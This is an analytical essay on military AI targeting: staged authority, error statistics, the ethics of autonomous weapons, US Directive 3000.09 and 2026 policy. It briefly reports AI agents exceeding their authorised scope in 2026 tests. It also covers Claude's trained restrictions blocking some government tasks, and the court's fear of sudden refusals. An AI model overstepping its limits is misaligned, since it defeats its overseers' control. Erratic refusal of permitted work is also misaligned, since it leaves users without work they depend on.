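Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose rolling out a new type of system gradually, so that its early use carries an acceptable risk and safe operation supports wider use. The 2021 version of the paper, which concerns self-driving cars, aims for moderate confidence about the early phases of operation instead of proof of safety for all future use. This is easier because a system has fewer chances to fail in a short period. After 299 clean trials, a system could still have a failure rate of 1%. At that rate, the chance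 of at least one failure is 2% in its next two attacks and 63% in its next 100.

Probasco and colleagues want commanders to be able to reverse a deployment, and to adjust or end it when conditions change, much as they already tighten and loosen rules of engagement. The Pentagon's test manual for AI-enabled systems, DoD Manual 5000.101 (2024), tells testers to support ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode if the system performs poorly.

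The four stages below, including all their numbers, are an invented example for the lorry software and do not come from these sources. They are meant to show what a complete scheme would have to specify. A "verified case" is a recommendation to attack where someone has established what the target was. The cases must be reasonably independent and come from the area where the unit will use the system.

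| Stage | Evidence required to enter | Monitoring | Grounds for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice only: staff must identify each target from other evidence | Hidden test cases from the intended area; trained users | Check a sample of the objects the software listed and left out | Errors concentrated in one place or type of object |
| 2. A person approves each attack | 59 verified cases with no wrong target; reviewers refuse 80% of planted errors | Investigate a random sample of strikes and refusals | A wrong strike, or a catch rate below 80% |
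| 3. Supervised attack: one small area, two attacks at most | 299 verified cases with no wrong target; operators can abort in time | Investigate every attack | A wrong attack, or an unreliable link |
| 4. Wider limits: up to 20 attacks | 2,995 verified cases with no wrong target, covering the added conditions | Investigate attacks at random; repeat hidden tests | A wrong attack, a new type of decoy or a change in the data |

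The numbers are meant to keep the risk steady as human checks weaken. At the second stage, the software could be wrong 5% of the time, but if reviewers caught 80% of the errors, only one wrong attack would get through for every 100 recommendations. At the third stage nobody approves the attacks, so the software's own error rate has to be below 1%. A mission with two attacks at a 1% error rate would average 0.02 wrong attacks, as would one with 20 attacks at 0.1%. Whether 0.02 is acceptable is a moral and legal question.

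After a move to a new area or a substantial update, the system would be limited to giving advice until it passed new tests. This rule is strict, but running old cases through the new version could shorten the wait. General-purpose AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in several tests in 2026, so the tests for the third stage should also check whether a system stays within its limits when crossing them would help it finish the task.

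Few units could verify 2,995 independent cases before the software or the enemy changed, so the lorry software might never get past the third stage. A ship's gun has a better chance, because a navy could use simulated missiles for some of the cases. Probasco and colleagues explain that simulation works best where engineers understand the physics and can check the results, as with missiles, and much less well where the outcome depends on human behaviour. An army therefore can't simulate the residents of a town nearly as convincingly.

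After a single wrong attack, the sensible course is to suspend the system, investigate, and restore its authority if the error turns out to be isolated. This will sometimes suspend a good system, since even one with a true error rate of 0.1% has about a 10% chance of at least one error in 100 attacks. But the commander doesn't know the true rate, and waiting for a pattern of errors would risk more wrong attacks.

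Kreps proposes tying authority to the software's confidence in each identification. High confidence might permit immediate action, medium confidence would require human review, and at low confidence staff would collect more information. This is simple to teach and would help allies who currently use different thresholds. But confidence bands would be safe only where someone had recently checked how often high scores were correct, and they are better used within a stage than as a replacement for one.

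*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, proposes an even simpler rule. It asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. Five seconds may prevent a reflexive click, but it isn't long enough to open the footage. Even with 20 seconds, the reviewers in the earlier example caught only a fifth of the errors.

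### Keeping the count honest

The scheme depends on people finding and recording errors after the system enters service. Kreps proposes attaching the time, model version, threshold and supporting evidence to every AI-assisted recommendation. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, suggests that units record the model, its confidence and the checks people made for each AI-derived strike, and send these records to higher levels for wider review. A unit could use such records to count verified cases separately for each version and place. It may not otherwise know which version made a mistake.

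Incident reports alone can't establish an error rate, because they leave out both the cases in which nothing went wrong and the errors nobody noticed. They are useful because they reveal types of fault that other units can then look for, which is why Probasco and colleagues want the military to share reports with developers and other users, and to publish some of them.

Near misses, the errors that reviewers catch before an attack, are also worth reporting. If reviewers catch 80% of the software's errors, they stop four for every one that leads to an attack. A unit that reports only mistaken attacks loses most of what it could learn about those errors, and learns the rest only after serious harm.

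Someone has to collect these reports, and Probasco and colleagues recommend an AI safety officer in each unit, modelled on existing weapons safety officers, to advise operators and document incidents. In CSET's later version, a "Responsible AI Officer" would also report incidents to a higher authority, which matters when the officer's own commander is pressing for more targets. Neither description includes the power to suspend a system, so a problem may continue after the officer has documented it. There is as yet no evidence that such officers reduce errors.

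The Pentagon's manual requires a separate set of test cases that developers never see, so that they can't tune the software to the test. The set includes unfamiliar examples and may include misleading inputs. It has to grow, since old cases may not include the enemy's new camouflage, and testers need to report results vaguely enough that developers can't work out the cases from repeated attempts. The manual also has a large gap. As issued in December 2024, it doesn't apply to generative AI, which includes the language models that now feed material into Maven.

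Hidden test cases measure the software but not the officers who review its recommendations. To test the officers, a unit has to show them wrong recommendations on purpose, and it should do this in exercises, where missing one can't kill anybody. Kreps suggests giving several units identical inputs and comparing their responses, to see whether one unit accepts what another refuses. She also cautions that exercises can overstate readiness if they lack the stress and surprises of combat. Officers who catch 80% of the planted errors in a calm exercise will probably catch no more than that in combat.

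Practice without the aid helps people keep the skills to do the work themselves. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeatedly deferring to AI may erode people's ability to make complex assessments. If that happens, a commander can't withdraw the system's authority without losing the ability to do the work. Staff cuts make the problem worse. If Maven developed a fault, a cell of 20 people doing the work of 2,000 could go back to the old methods, but it would produce far less, and its commander would be under great pressure to keep the software running.

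Regular manual sessions would preserve some skill and show how many targets the unit could handle if it had to switch the software off. They would also show how often people make mistakes without it, which is the error rate the software has to beat. The sessions take time, and no one knows how much practice is enough.

### When the war won't wait

One objection is that soldiers under fire can't wait for 299 verified cases. Kreps describes gains from fast deployment, including shorter delays between detecting a target and attacking it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that people would always make the final decision to shoot, but that AI could cut work that took hours or days to seconds. An army that spends a year collecting evidence may lose people whom the system would have saved. US policy partly allows for this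 by letting senior review be waived in urgent cases.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) observes that developers can resolve the remaining uncertainty about a self-driving car only by deploying it at scale, yet that same uncertainty makes deployment hard to justify. The paper proposes combining testing and sound engineering before deployment with feedback and a strong safety culture afterwards. A targeting system presents the same difficulty, and the people it puts at risk never agreed to its use.

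Staged authority answers much of this objection because it lets a unit use the system from the start, and advice alone can speed up the search for targets. War also produces cases quickly. A unit that receives 1,000 recommendations a day and establishes the truth about 30 of them would reach 299 verified cases within ten days. Because those cases would all come from the same ten days of weather and fighting, they would justify wider authority only in similar conditions. That may be all the commander needs for now.

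Urgency can change how much risk is worth taking, but 20 trials without a failure still leave a failure rate of 13.9% possible. A commander may reasonably accept that risk to protect a base under drone attack, especially if the only alternative is unguided artillery that would endanger more civilians. The system's risk should be compared with the risk of what the unit would otherwise do, which the error rate from its manual sessions can help estimate.

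If a commander widens authority before there is enough evidence, the order should list what is still unknown and expire on a set date. Otherwise an emergency measure can become permanent without anyone checking the results.

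## Arguments for tighter and looser limits

Under staged authority, a weapon with a good enough record can eventually be allowed to attack without anyone's approval. Some critics reject this because they think a machine shouldn't choose which people to kill, even if it never picks the wrong ones. Most other arguments on both sides depend on checkable facts, such as how fast an attack arrives or how often soldiers hit the wrong target.

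### Whether a machine may choose whom to kill

The argument from dignity is based on the seriousness of killing. Christof Heyns, a former UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, held that a person should decide afresh each time whether to use force. On this view, a machine can't give that decision the seriousness it requires, because it has neither morals nor a life to lose. A weapon that selects people as targets therefore treats them as objects, however accurate it is.

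The law professor Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that an autonomous weapon carries out targeting rules that people wrote, so the decision to kill is made by whoever activates it, not by the weapon. He adds that the objection would also apply to much of ordinary warfare. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet knows nothing about the individuals below, and drone operators have mostly attacked groups of men who fitted a pattern, without knowing who they were.

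This shows that autonomous weapons aren't unique, but not that the other practices were acceptable. Someone who objects to killing people for fitting a pattern can object to both. Heller's better example is the Mark 46 torpedo, which since the 1960s has attacked any submarine it finds within range. Few things in the sea resemble a submarine, so the torpedo is a good precedent for letting weapons search for warships, which the ICRC would allow anyway, but a poor one for letting them search for people.

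Heller admits that nobody can refute the view that avoiding dehumanisation matters more than avoiding mistaken deaths. Many critics are less absolute. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow grants that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics had acknowledged, though he still finds such targeting unethical.

Heyns's first premise also applies to decision-support systems. If a person must decide afresh about each death, an officer who takes 20 seconds to confirm that a target is a man hasn't met the requirement, even though a human formally approved the strike.

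### Who answers for a wrongful death

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom to charge instead, and argues as follows:

1. A war can be just only if there is someone whom others can fairly hold responsible for each death.
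2. The programmers don't qualify, because they could neither predict nor control a machine that learns from experience.
3. The commander doesn't qualify either, because he didn't control the machine's choice.
4. The machine can't be responsible, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

This has become known as the responsibility gap. Sparrow's argument concerns machines that act on something like their own beliefs and desires. He compares weapons already in use to artillery shells that may land in the wrong place, for which the commander remains responsible. His argument therefore wouldn't apply to the lorry software. Some philosophers doubt that it applies to any machine. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) calls it incoherent to imagine a weapon that makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them.

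Sparrow answers that child soldiers are already like this, because they are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too immature to bear the blame themselves. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use the same example against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them, and nobody doubts that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings that followed. Giving a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to perform it is negligence, and the same would hold for a machine.

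Simpson and Müller do find a smaller gap, between responsibility and blame. A company that sells a malaria drug knows that a few patients will hallucinate. It is responsible for those hallucinations, but it may not be to blame for them if the drug meets a reasonable standard. Simpson and Müller think weapons can meet such a standard too, provided that the weapons distribute risk fairly and public authorities regulate their design. But fairness is harder to achieve with weapons than with the drug, because the patient accepts a risk for his own protection, while a villager near a target may face the risk without any benefit.

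Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. This would answer Sparrow's complaint that blaming the commander is unfair, since the person would have volunteered. It would do little for the victims unless someone later enforced the promise. Although people planned and approved the strike on the school in Minab, the US government still hadn't publicly accepted responsibility six months later.

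Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe a related psychological worry, a "moral buffer" between people and responsibility for what a weapon does. An officer might feel less responsible for a strike because software proposed it, even if a court would readily find him responsible.

### Judgment in context

The legal duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution require judgment about the particular situation. The ICRC argues that people must make these judgments because the duties bind people. They may use software to help, but an officer who relies on a single system's output to decide whether an object is a lawful target has probably not met the legal duty to assess the available information.

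Heller thinks critics exaggerate how much understanding the law requires. An enemy soldier in uniform is generally a lawful target even when asleep, so the attacker often needs only to recognise the uniform. As evidence that machines can do this, he cites software that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, into 1,000 categories with 94.78% accuracy, about as well as people. But accuracy on shop photographs is weak evidence that software could identify a muddy soldier 300 metres away. Recognising the uniform also isn't enough, because soldiers who surrender are still wearing theirs. Software also can't tell from a photograph how much destroying a bridge would help a campaign.

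The ICRC's argument doesn't require someone to approve every shot. A warship's captain can judge in advance that incoming missiles are lawful targets, but nobody can make that judgment in advance about the people in a town.

### Repeated errors and escalation

The ICRC also warns that machine-learning systems can fail in ways testers didn't anticipate, and that one error can carry through every later step. Identical copies of a program share its faults, which strengthens the case for a cap on attacks.

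Suppose 1,000 pilots make one attack each in a battle, and each has an independent 2% chance of hitting the wrong target. Most battles will have about 20 wrong attacks. Now suppose software makes the 1,000 attacks instead. It makes no errors in 99 battles out of 100, but gets every attack wrong in the remaining one because the enemy has found a disguise that fools it. The software averages ten wrong attacks per battle, half as many as the pilots, but it can make 1,000 in a single battle.

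If every drone runs the same software, one update can correct a fault in all of them once someone finds it, whereas 1,000 pilots would need retraining. The update won't help people in the battle where the fault appears if the drones have all attacked within the same minute.

If two sides' systems react to each other within seconds, fighting could spread before any leader has chosen to widen it. As an example of how this might happen, Balis and O'Neill cite a 2010 episode in which one automated trading program set off a spiral and the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points in 20 minutes. Officials can suspend trading on a stock exchange, but neither side in a war can suspend the other's weapons. Because of this danger of escalation, critics conclude that people should control any decision that could start or enlarge a war.

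They also recount the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose warning system reported five American missiles in 1983. The report didn't feel right to him, so he didn't pass it on immediately, and there was no attack. A more obedient officer might have reported it at once. The case is therefore better evidence for giving people time to doubt a machine than for the idea that having a human present is enough.

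Heller considers a different strategic objection the most persuasive of all. If machines replace soldiers, a democracy loses fewer of its own people in a war and may start one more readily. He thinks critics understate the problem, because weapons that killed fewer civilians would also make war easier to accept. He replies that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect. That is true, but it would hardly reassure a government that worries about starting wars too easily.

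### Whether machines would do better than soldiers

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the humanitarian case for looser limits. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge. A machine has none of these feelings and doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target hasn't been clearly identified. Machines may therefore eventually harm fewer civilians than soldiers do. If they do, Arkin thinks there may be a moral duty to use them, and Heyns himself accepted that such a duty could exist.

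Arkin expected machines to outperform soldiers in narrow situations, "but not soon and not easily". He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. The US Army partly funded his research, which had produced a prototype that he had tested only in simulation.

He cites the Vincennes as a case in which people under stress fitted new information to what they already believed, and the ship's data support him. But machines, which don't feel stress, also misidentify aircraft. In 2003 the Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. How readily a machine fires also depends on its settings. A commander who is frightened, or under pressure to find more targets, can lower the confidence threshold, and every copy of the system will then fire on weaker evidence.

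Arkin also suggests that robots working alongside soldiers could record violations of the law, and that their presence alone might prevent some. This could be valuable, but it is not a reason to let the robots fire, because it requires only cameras and a secure record.

A fair comparison would give soldiers and the machine the same scenes, information and rules. The scenes would have to include people surrendering, wounded fighters and armed police, in realistic proportions. Each scene would need a known right answer so that researchers could count both wrongful attacks and missed threats. Soldiers using good software should form a third group, because removing the person makes sense only if the machine alone does better than the two together. Researchers would need about 2,300 independent judgments from each group to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% error rate from a 2% one.

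Even that test would use recordings, so it would leave out fear and an enemy who adapts. Field data would have to come from similar missions and include investigations of who died. Arkin offers no such data, and Heller relies mainly on psychological research into human error and on progress in sensors and AI. The wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran haven't produced a published comparison either. Israeli officers put Lavender's accuracy at about 90% but gave no matching figure for analysts working without it. Armed forces may hold unpublished comparisons. Until someone releases one, it is reasonable to hypothesize either that machines would kill fewer civilians or that they would kill more.

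### Speed against missiles and speed against people

One argument for looser limits is that a weapon must be free to fire without approval because some attacks arrive before a person can assess them, and people die when the response is late.

In missile defence, both premises are often true. The warship's crew had 17 seconds, and a missile has no one aboard. Balis and O'Neill argue that in most cases the danger of responding late may exceed that of occasional accidents, because these systems work within narrow limits that engineers have tested. Patriot's record supports this argument for ballistic missiles, but not when many friendly aircraft are flying nearby. A crew can switch to automatic fire when a missile attack is likely and switch back afterwards, so the argument doesn't justify permanent authority to fire.

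The argument from speed fails for a planned strike on a person, such as a man asleep at home, because officers have time to look at the evidence. If they wait an hour, they may lose the chance to kill him, which can matter a great deal if he is planning an attack. But waiting can also protect other people. The ICRC points out that militaries have recognised "tactical patience", a deliberately slower tempo, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

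Fleeting targets, such as a crew setting up a rocket launcher, fall between these cases. People could die if a strike is delayed by a few minutes, so a commander has a good reason to shorten the review, and perhaps to station a reviewer with the unit. A few minutes is still enough time for someone to look at the footage.

### Jamming and rivals without limits

Sparrow opposed autonomous weapons but explained why armies would want them. An enemy can disable a weapon that depends on a link to a human overseer, so armies will face pressure to let weapons choose targets on their own.

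Jamming in Ukraine has shown that drones relying on a radio link are vulnerable, but terminal guidance and fibre-optic cables both help without letting a drone pick a new target. Under that restriction, some drones will be lost and some targets will escape, which an army short of drones may find hard to accept.

The argument about rivals is similar. Sparrow predicted that once one country had weapons that worked without oversight, every other country would have a strong incentive to follow, because weapons that wait for a person would lose to those that don't. Balis and O'Neill likewise argue, more generally, that when one side uses AI to speed up its decisions, the other comes under pressure to do the same.

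Simpson and Müller defend the use of autonomous weapons, but they reject this reasoning. They note that many states agreed in 1997 to give up anti-personnel landmines, which were useful weapons, and add that it is easier to give up a weapon before armies depend on it. However, the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, which weakens the precedent. Compliance with limits on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify, because an inspector can count mines, but a software update could make a supervised drone autonomous with no visible change.

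Still, a rival without limits has an advantage only if its weapons work. An army gains little from fast drones if they attack its own lorries or plywood decoys. The argument about rivals is strongest for defences against fast weapons, where a few seconds decide the outcome, and weakest for attacks on people in towns, where killing more civilians doesn't necessarily help a rival win more battles.

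### Whether existing law is enough

Arkin argues that existing law already limits armed forces to weapons that can distinguish lawful targets and avoid disproportionate harm, and that people who develop or use a weapon outside those limits should be held responsible. He therefore thinks the law seems, at first glance, to cover autonomous weapons, and that controlling their use would work better than an unenforceable ban. He cites a pope's 1139 ban on the crossbow as an example of such a ban.

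His premise about the law is right, and few advocates of tighter limits dispute it. They reply that a general duty doesn't specify how large an area a weapon may search, how long it may stay active or what evidence a commander should have first. Two commanders reading the same law in good faith could set search limits of 1 and 100 square kilometres. The ICRC adds that the way people interact with such systems may make it harder to enforce individual criminal responsibility, so the existing duties may deter less than they appear to. A specific rule would be easier to follow and to check, though it could become outdated sooner.

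### Trust as a danger and trust as a goal

The two sides also expect users to make different mistakes. Advocates of tighter limits mostly expect users to trust the system too much. The ICRC notes that one system can now merge steps that used to involve several people, so the last person may be left to decide only whether to rely on its output. That decision gets harder as the system merges more steps.

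Some advocates of adoption worry more about distrust. Balis and O'Neill warn that without trust, armed forces will adopt AI more slowly than some adversaries. They cite NASA, which underused the autonomy of its early Mars rovers because engineers feared the consequences of a failure. The same unit can trust AI too much at one time and too little at another. Its officers may approve routine labels without looking, then ignore the software for a month after one visible mistake.

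Balis worked for QinetiQ, a defence technology company, when she and O'Neill wrote their paper. They argue that AI will enter too many military decisions, at too high a speed, for "meaningful human control" to still provide enough confidence. They also argue that more oversight of the technology wouldn't prevent accidental or deliberate misuse. They conclude that armed forces should concentrate on training, how headquarters work and officers who know enough to challenge the software.

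The paper is right that adding an approver doesn't by itself produce a check, as the 20-second reviews showed. But it treats control mainly as a way to make people confident in AI. Those who demand meaningful human control want it to protect the people a weapon might kill, who gain nothing from an officer's confidence. The paper partly concedes this, accepting that human oversight may sometimes be the only protection against a biased or inscrutable system. It also warns against trusting a system and then forgetting about it, and suggests ongoing checks like those that keep aircraft fit to fly.

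The main disagreement is over what to do when people can't keep up with the system. Balis and O'Neill would reorganise the people around the faster system, while the ICRC suggests that some systems may need to work at human speed. Reorganising people makes sense for a ship under missile attack, but working at human speed is better suited to going through a list of buildings to strike.

One of the paper's examples shows why trust is harder to justify in targeting. When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, its paratroopers lost confidence. The army helped restore it by requiring the machine's supervisor to jump with a parachute chosen at random from those the machine had packed. A single safe jump is weak evidence, since by the usual statistical standard it can't rule out even a 90% failure rate. But the rule gave the supervisor a strong reason to make sure that every parachute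 was good. Officers who supervise a targeting system don't face the same personal risk from its errors, because they don't live in the buildings it recommends as targets.

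## National policies, supplier terms and treaty talks

Officers who approve targets seldom suffer the consequences of a wrong one, so the pressure to check properly has to come from orders, contracts or law. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The United States has one of the most detailed national policies, but the Pentagon wrote it and can change it, and in June 2026 the president ordered an update.

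### How the US directive works

The U.S. Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that U.S. policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports. One of the policy's conditions is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

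The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. In a 2018 paper, the US government explained that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Judgment covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and it doesn't require manual control. A captain who switches on the ship's gun because missiles are likely has therefore exercised judgment without picking any targets. A commander who sends a drone to search a town has also exercised some judgment, but the directive provides no way to decide whether it was enough.

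The requirement also concerns the weapon's design more than its use. A screen that let officers study the footage for ten minutes would meet it, even if every officer approved after 20 seconds. When using the screen, officers have a separate duty to act with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

The testing duties are more concrete. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, look for unexpected behaviour, and confirm that engineers can reprogram the software quickly when a fault appears. After the first operational tests, the department must collect data and check that later changes haven't damaged critical safety features. Someone must also watch for changes in the surroundings, the incoming data and the way units use the weapon. If the lorry software were part of a weapon, this monitoring should catch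 its move from the desert to the town. The directive gives no acceptable error rate, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

Weapons that qualify for an exemption skip the senior review but still need tests and a legal review. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, the defences of bases and crewed vehicles, supervised systems that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, and autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The exempt defences may attack only equipment ("materiel"). An aircraft presumably still counts as materiel with a crew aboard, so Patriot's automatic mode would probably be exempt when it defends an occupied base, although its mistakes killed three airmen in 2003.

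Two provisions make the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons harder to stretch. Acquisition rules must require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Senior commanders must ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon outside its exemption without approval. A battalion that let an exempt drone choose its own targets without approval would breach the directive, even if the drone already had that capability.

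Congress requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, to report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and to notify Congress of any waiver. The committees can therefore ask questions, but these requirements do not let them veto a weapon.

The directive's largest gap for targeting software is that it doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons. Software that produces a target list is therefore outside it, even if that list determines which building a missile hits. The directive also doesn't mention automation bias. Its closest provisions require operators to learn a system's capabilities and limitations under realistic conditions, and displays to give clear feedback on the system's status. Good status feedback might have helped the Patriot officer who ordered the launchers to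 "ready" without realising that they would fire, but it would not tell an analyst whether a target identified last week as a launcher was actually a bus.

### US policy in 2026

In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that, according to the campaign group Human Rights Watch, apparently dropped the requirement for human judgment. Such an omission wouldn't repeal Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service still described the directive as US policy in late March, and the president's June order to update it treated it as still in force. The memo did more to change contracts, because in it Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" terms into the department's AI purchases.

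The targeting doctrine approved in April matters more to people who work with target lists, because it covers the whole process of choosing what to attack. It describes a future shift to AI that initiates actions while people monitor. How much would change depends on what counts as an action. Maven already does something similar if proposing a target or redirecting a satellite counts, but if AI initiates a strike, the person has moved from in the loop to on the loop. According to NDTV, the doctrine also says that fast warfare and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

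It also warns commanders against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix cautions that automation can't replace human thinking. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply them. The document isn't classified, but the newest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders can't check whether the warning comes with a procedure, such as a minimum review or a second source.

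President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline.

The memorandum neither repeats nor withdraws the standard of human judgment. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command" and are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and correct it as needed, which a person on the loop could do as well as one in the loop. The phrase "appropriate human oversight" appears only in a complaint that competitors have little regard for it. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) suggests that the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous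 warfare. It could, but the text would also permit an update that kept the current standard word for word.

Some of the memorandum's other demands would help with the problem of evidence. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system wasn't meant for. Officials had 120 days to produce standard test methods and a curriculum that teaches staff what AI can and can't do. But the memorandum also calls for the newest models to reach staff "without delay", and a unit that keeps getting new models will struggle to build a record on any of them.

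Just Security asked the Pentagon to use the update to explain where AI agents belong, meaning systems that carry out several steps on their own instead of only summarising information. In June the Pentagon announced a network of them for battle management and targeting, and promised to keep human judgment central. Suppose one agent finds a lorry, another assigns a drone to it, and the drone attacks only that lorry. The agents aren't weapons and the drone doesn't search for targets, yet no person chose the target. On a strict reading, the directive would treat the drone as autonomous, because a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only what an operator has selected, and an operator must be a person. A developer in a hurry might read it differently, so the update should settle the question.

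Congress could put some of this into law through the defence authorisation act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a Senate panel's approval of such rules, and Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards in the 2027 act. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that the bill was still unfinished in mid-November. Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) noted that they would take over the committees on 3 January 2027. Any provision that Republicans left out could return that year under Democratic chairs.

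The Pentagon is reorganising to field more autonomous systems. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described a follow-up memo that requires the command to begin operating on 1 October 2027. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces quickly, and the wording Vincent quotes contains nothing about human judgment.

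The Senate committee's version of the 2027 bill would create a similar command with authority over its own operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Putting testers close to users should help engineers learn of faults sooner. But an organisation created to speed up adoption would also help decide whether a system was ready. Directive 3000.09 gives the Pentagon's separate test office a role in judging whether weapons it oversees have met the standards. The updated directive would need to keep that role for the check to remain independent.

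### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon's classified networks. It wanted its contract to rule out using them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company regards domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, but it objects to autonomous weapons because it thinks AI isn't yet reliable enough. Better test results could in principle resolve the objection to autonomous weapons.

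Negotiations failed. On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes that designation as protection against sabotage by foreign adversaries. The war with Iran began on 28 February, and US forces used Claude in it despite Trump's order.

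Hegseth made two designations in March, each under a different law, and the courts have split over them. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban and an order barring military contractors from doing business with the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including asking the full court to review the decision.

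The appeals court's majority focused on what Anthropic could do to its own model. The company had trained restrictions into Claude that had already stopped it from performing some tasks for government users, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an operation overseas. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law against threats like foreign sabotage, and Anthropic had built in its safety restrictions openly.

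The judges ruled that the Pentagon had enough support for calling Claude a risk. They didn't have to decide whether any AI model is reliable enough to choose targets, and the ruling leaves that question open.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February announcement. OpenAI says the contract allows its models to be used for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That condition may weaken the clause, because US policy requires human judgment, and the Congressional Research Service stresses that judgment doesn't have to mean control. OpenAI also says the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules as they stood at signing, which would protect the clause if the updated directive turned out to be looser. It has said it would provide the models only through the cloud.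 This restricts one type of weapon more firmly, since a drone that has lost its link can't use a model running in a distant data centre.

### What a contract can enforce

If the Pentagon broke a term of its contract, the supplier could complain, stop providing the service or sue. But the supplier would first have to learn of the breach, which is hard when the work is classified, and by then the strike that broke the term would have happened. A lawsuit might recover money for the company, but it would not help people hit by mistake. The term also binds only the customer who signed it, and that customer can usually go to a competitor.

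A contract's wording determines which uses the supplier can object to. A ban on "fully autonomous weapons" would clearly cover a model that picks a drone's targets during flight, but it wouldn't cover the same model ranking 1,000 buildings for officers who approve each one in 20 seconds, although the model might influence far more deaths that way. If the model wrote code for the drone's software, the supplier and the customer would probably disagree after the work was done about whether the ban applied.

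A supplier can train a model to refuse certain requests, or put a filter in front of it, and neither restriction depends on finding out about a breach. But the model receives only the request, and a request to find every rocket launcher in a picture looks the same whether it comes from a test range, an analyst's desk or an armed drone. In deciding how strictly to train the model, the supplier therefore has to accept either that it will refuse some harmless work or that it will allow some of what the term prohibits.

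The appeals court's worry about sudden refusals is reasonable for any system that soldiers depend on in an emergency. A crew can't plan around a gun that sometimes fails to fire for unexplained reasons, as they could around one that never fires beyond 5 kilometres. The worry applies much more to hidden or erratic restrictions than to ones that the supplier has documented and the unit has practised with. Armed forces already accept operating limits from manufacturers, such as a maximum temperature for a missile battery, and "not reliable enough to choose targets" could be a limit of the same kind.

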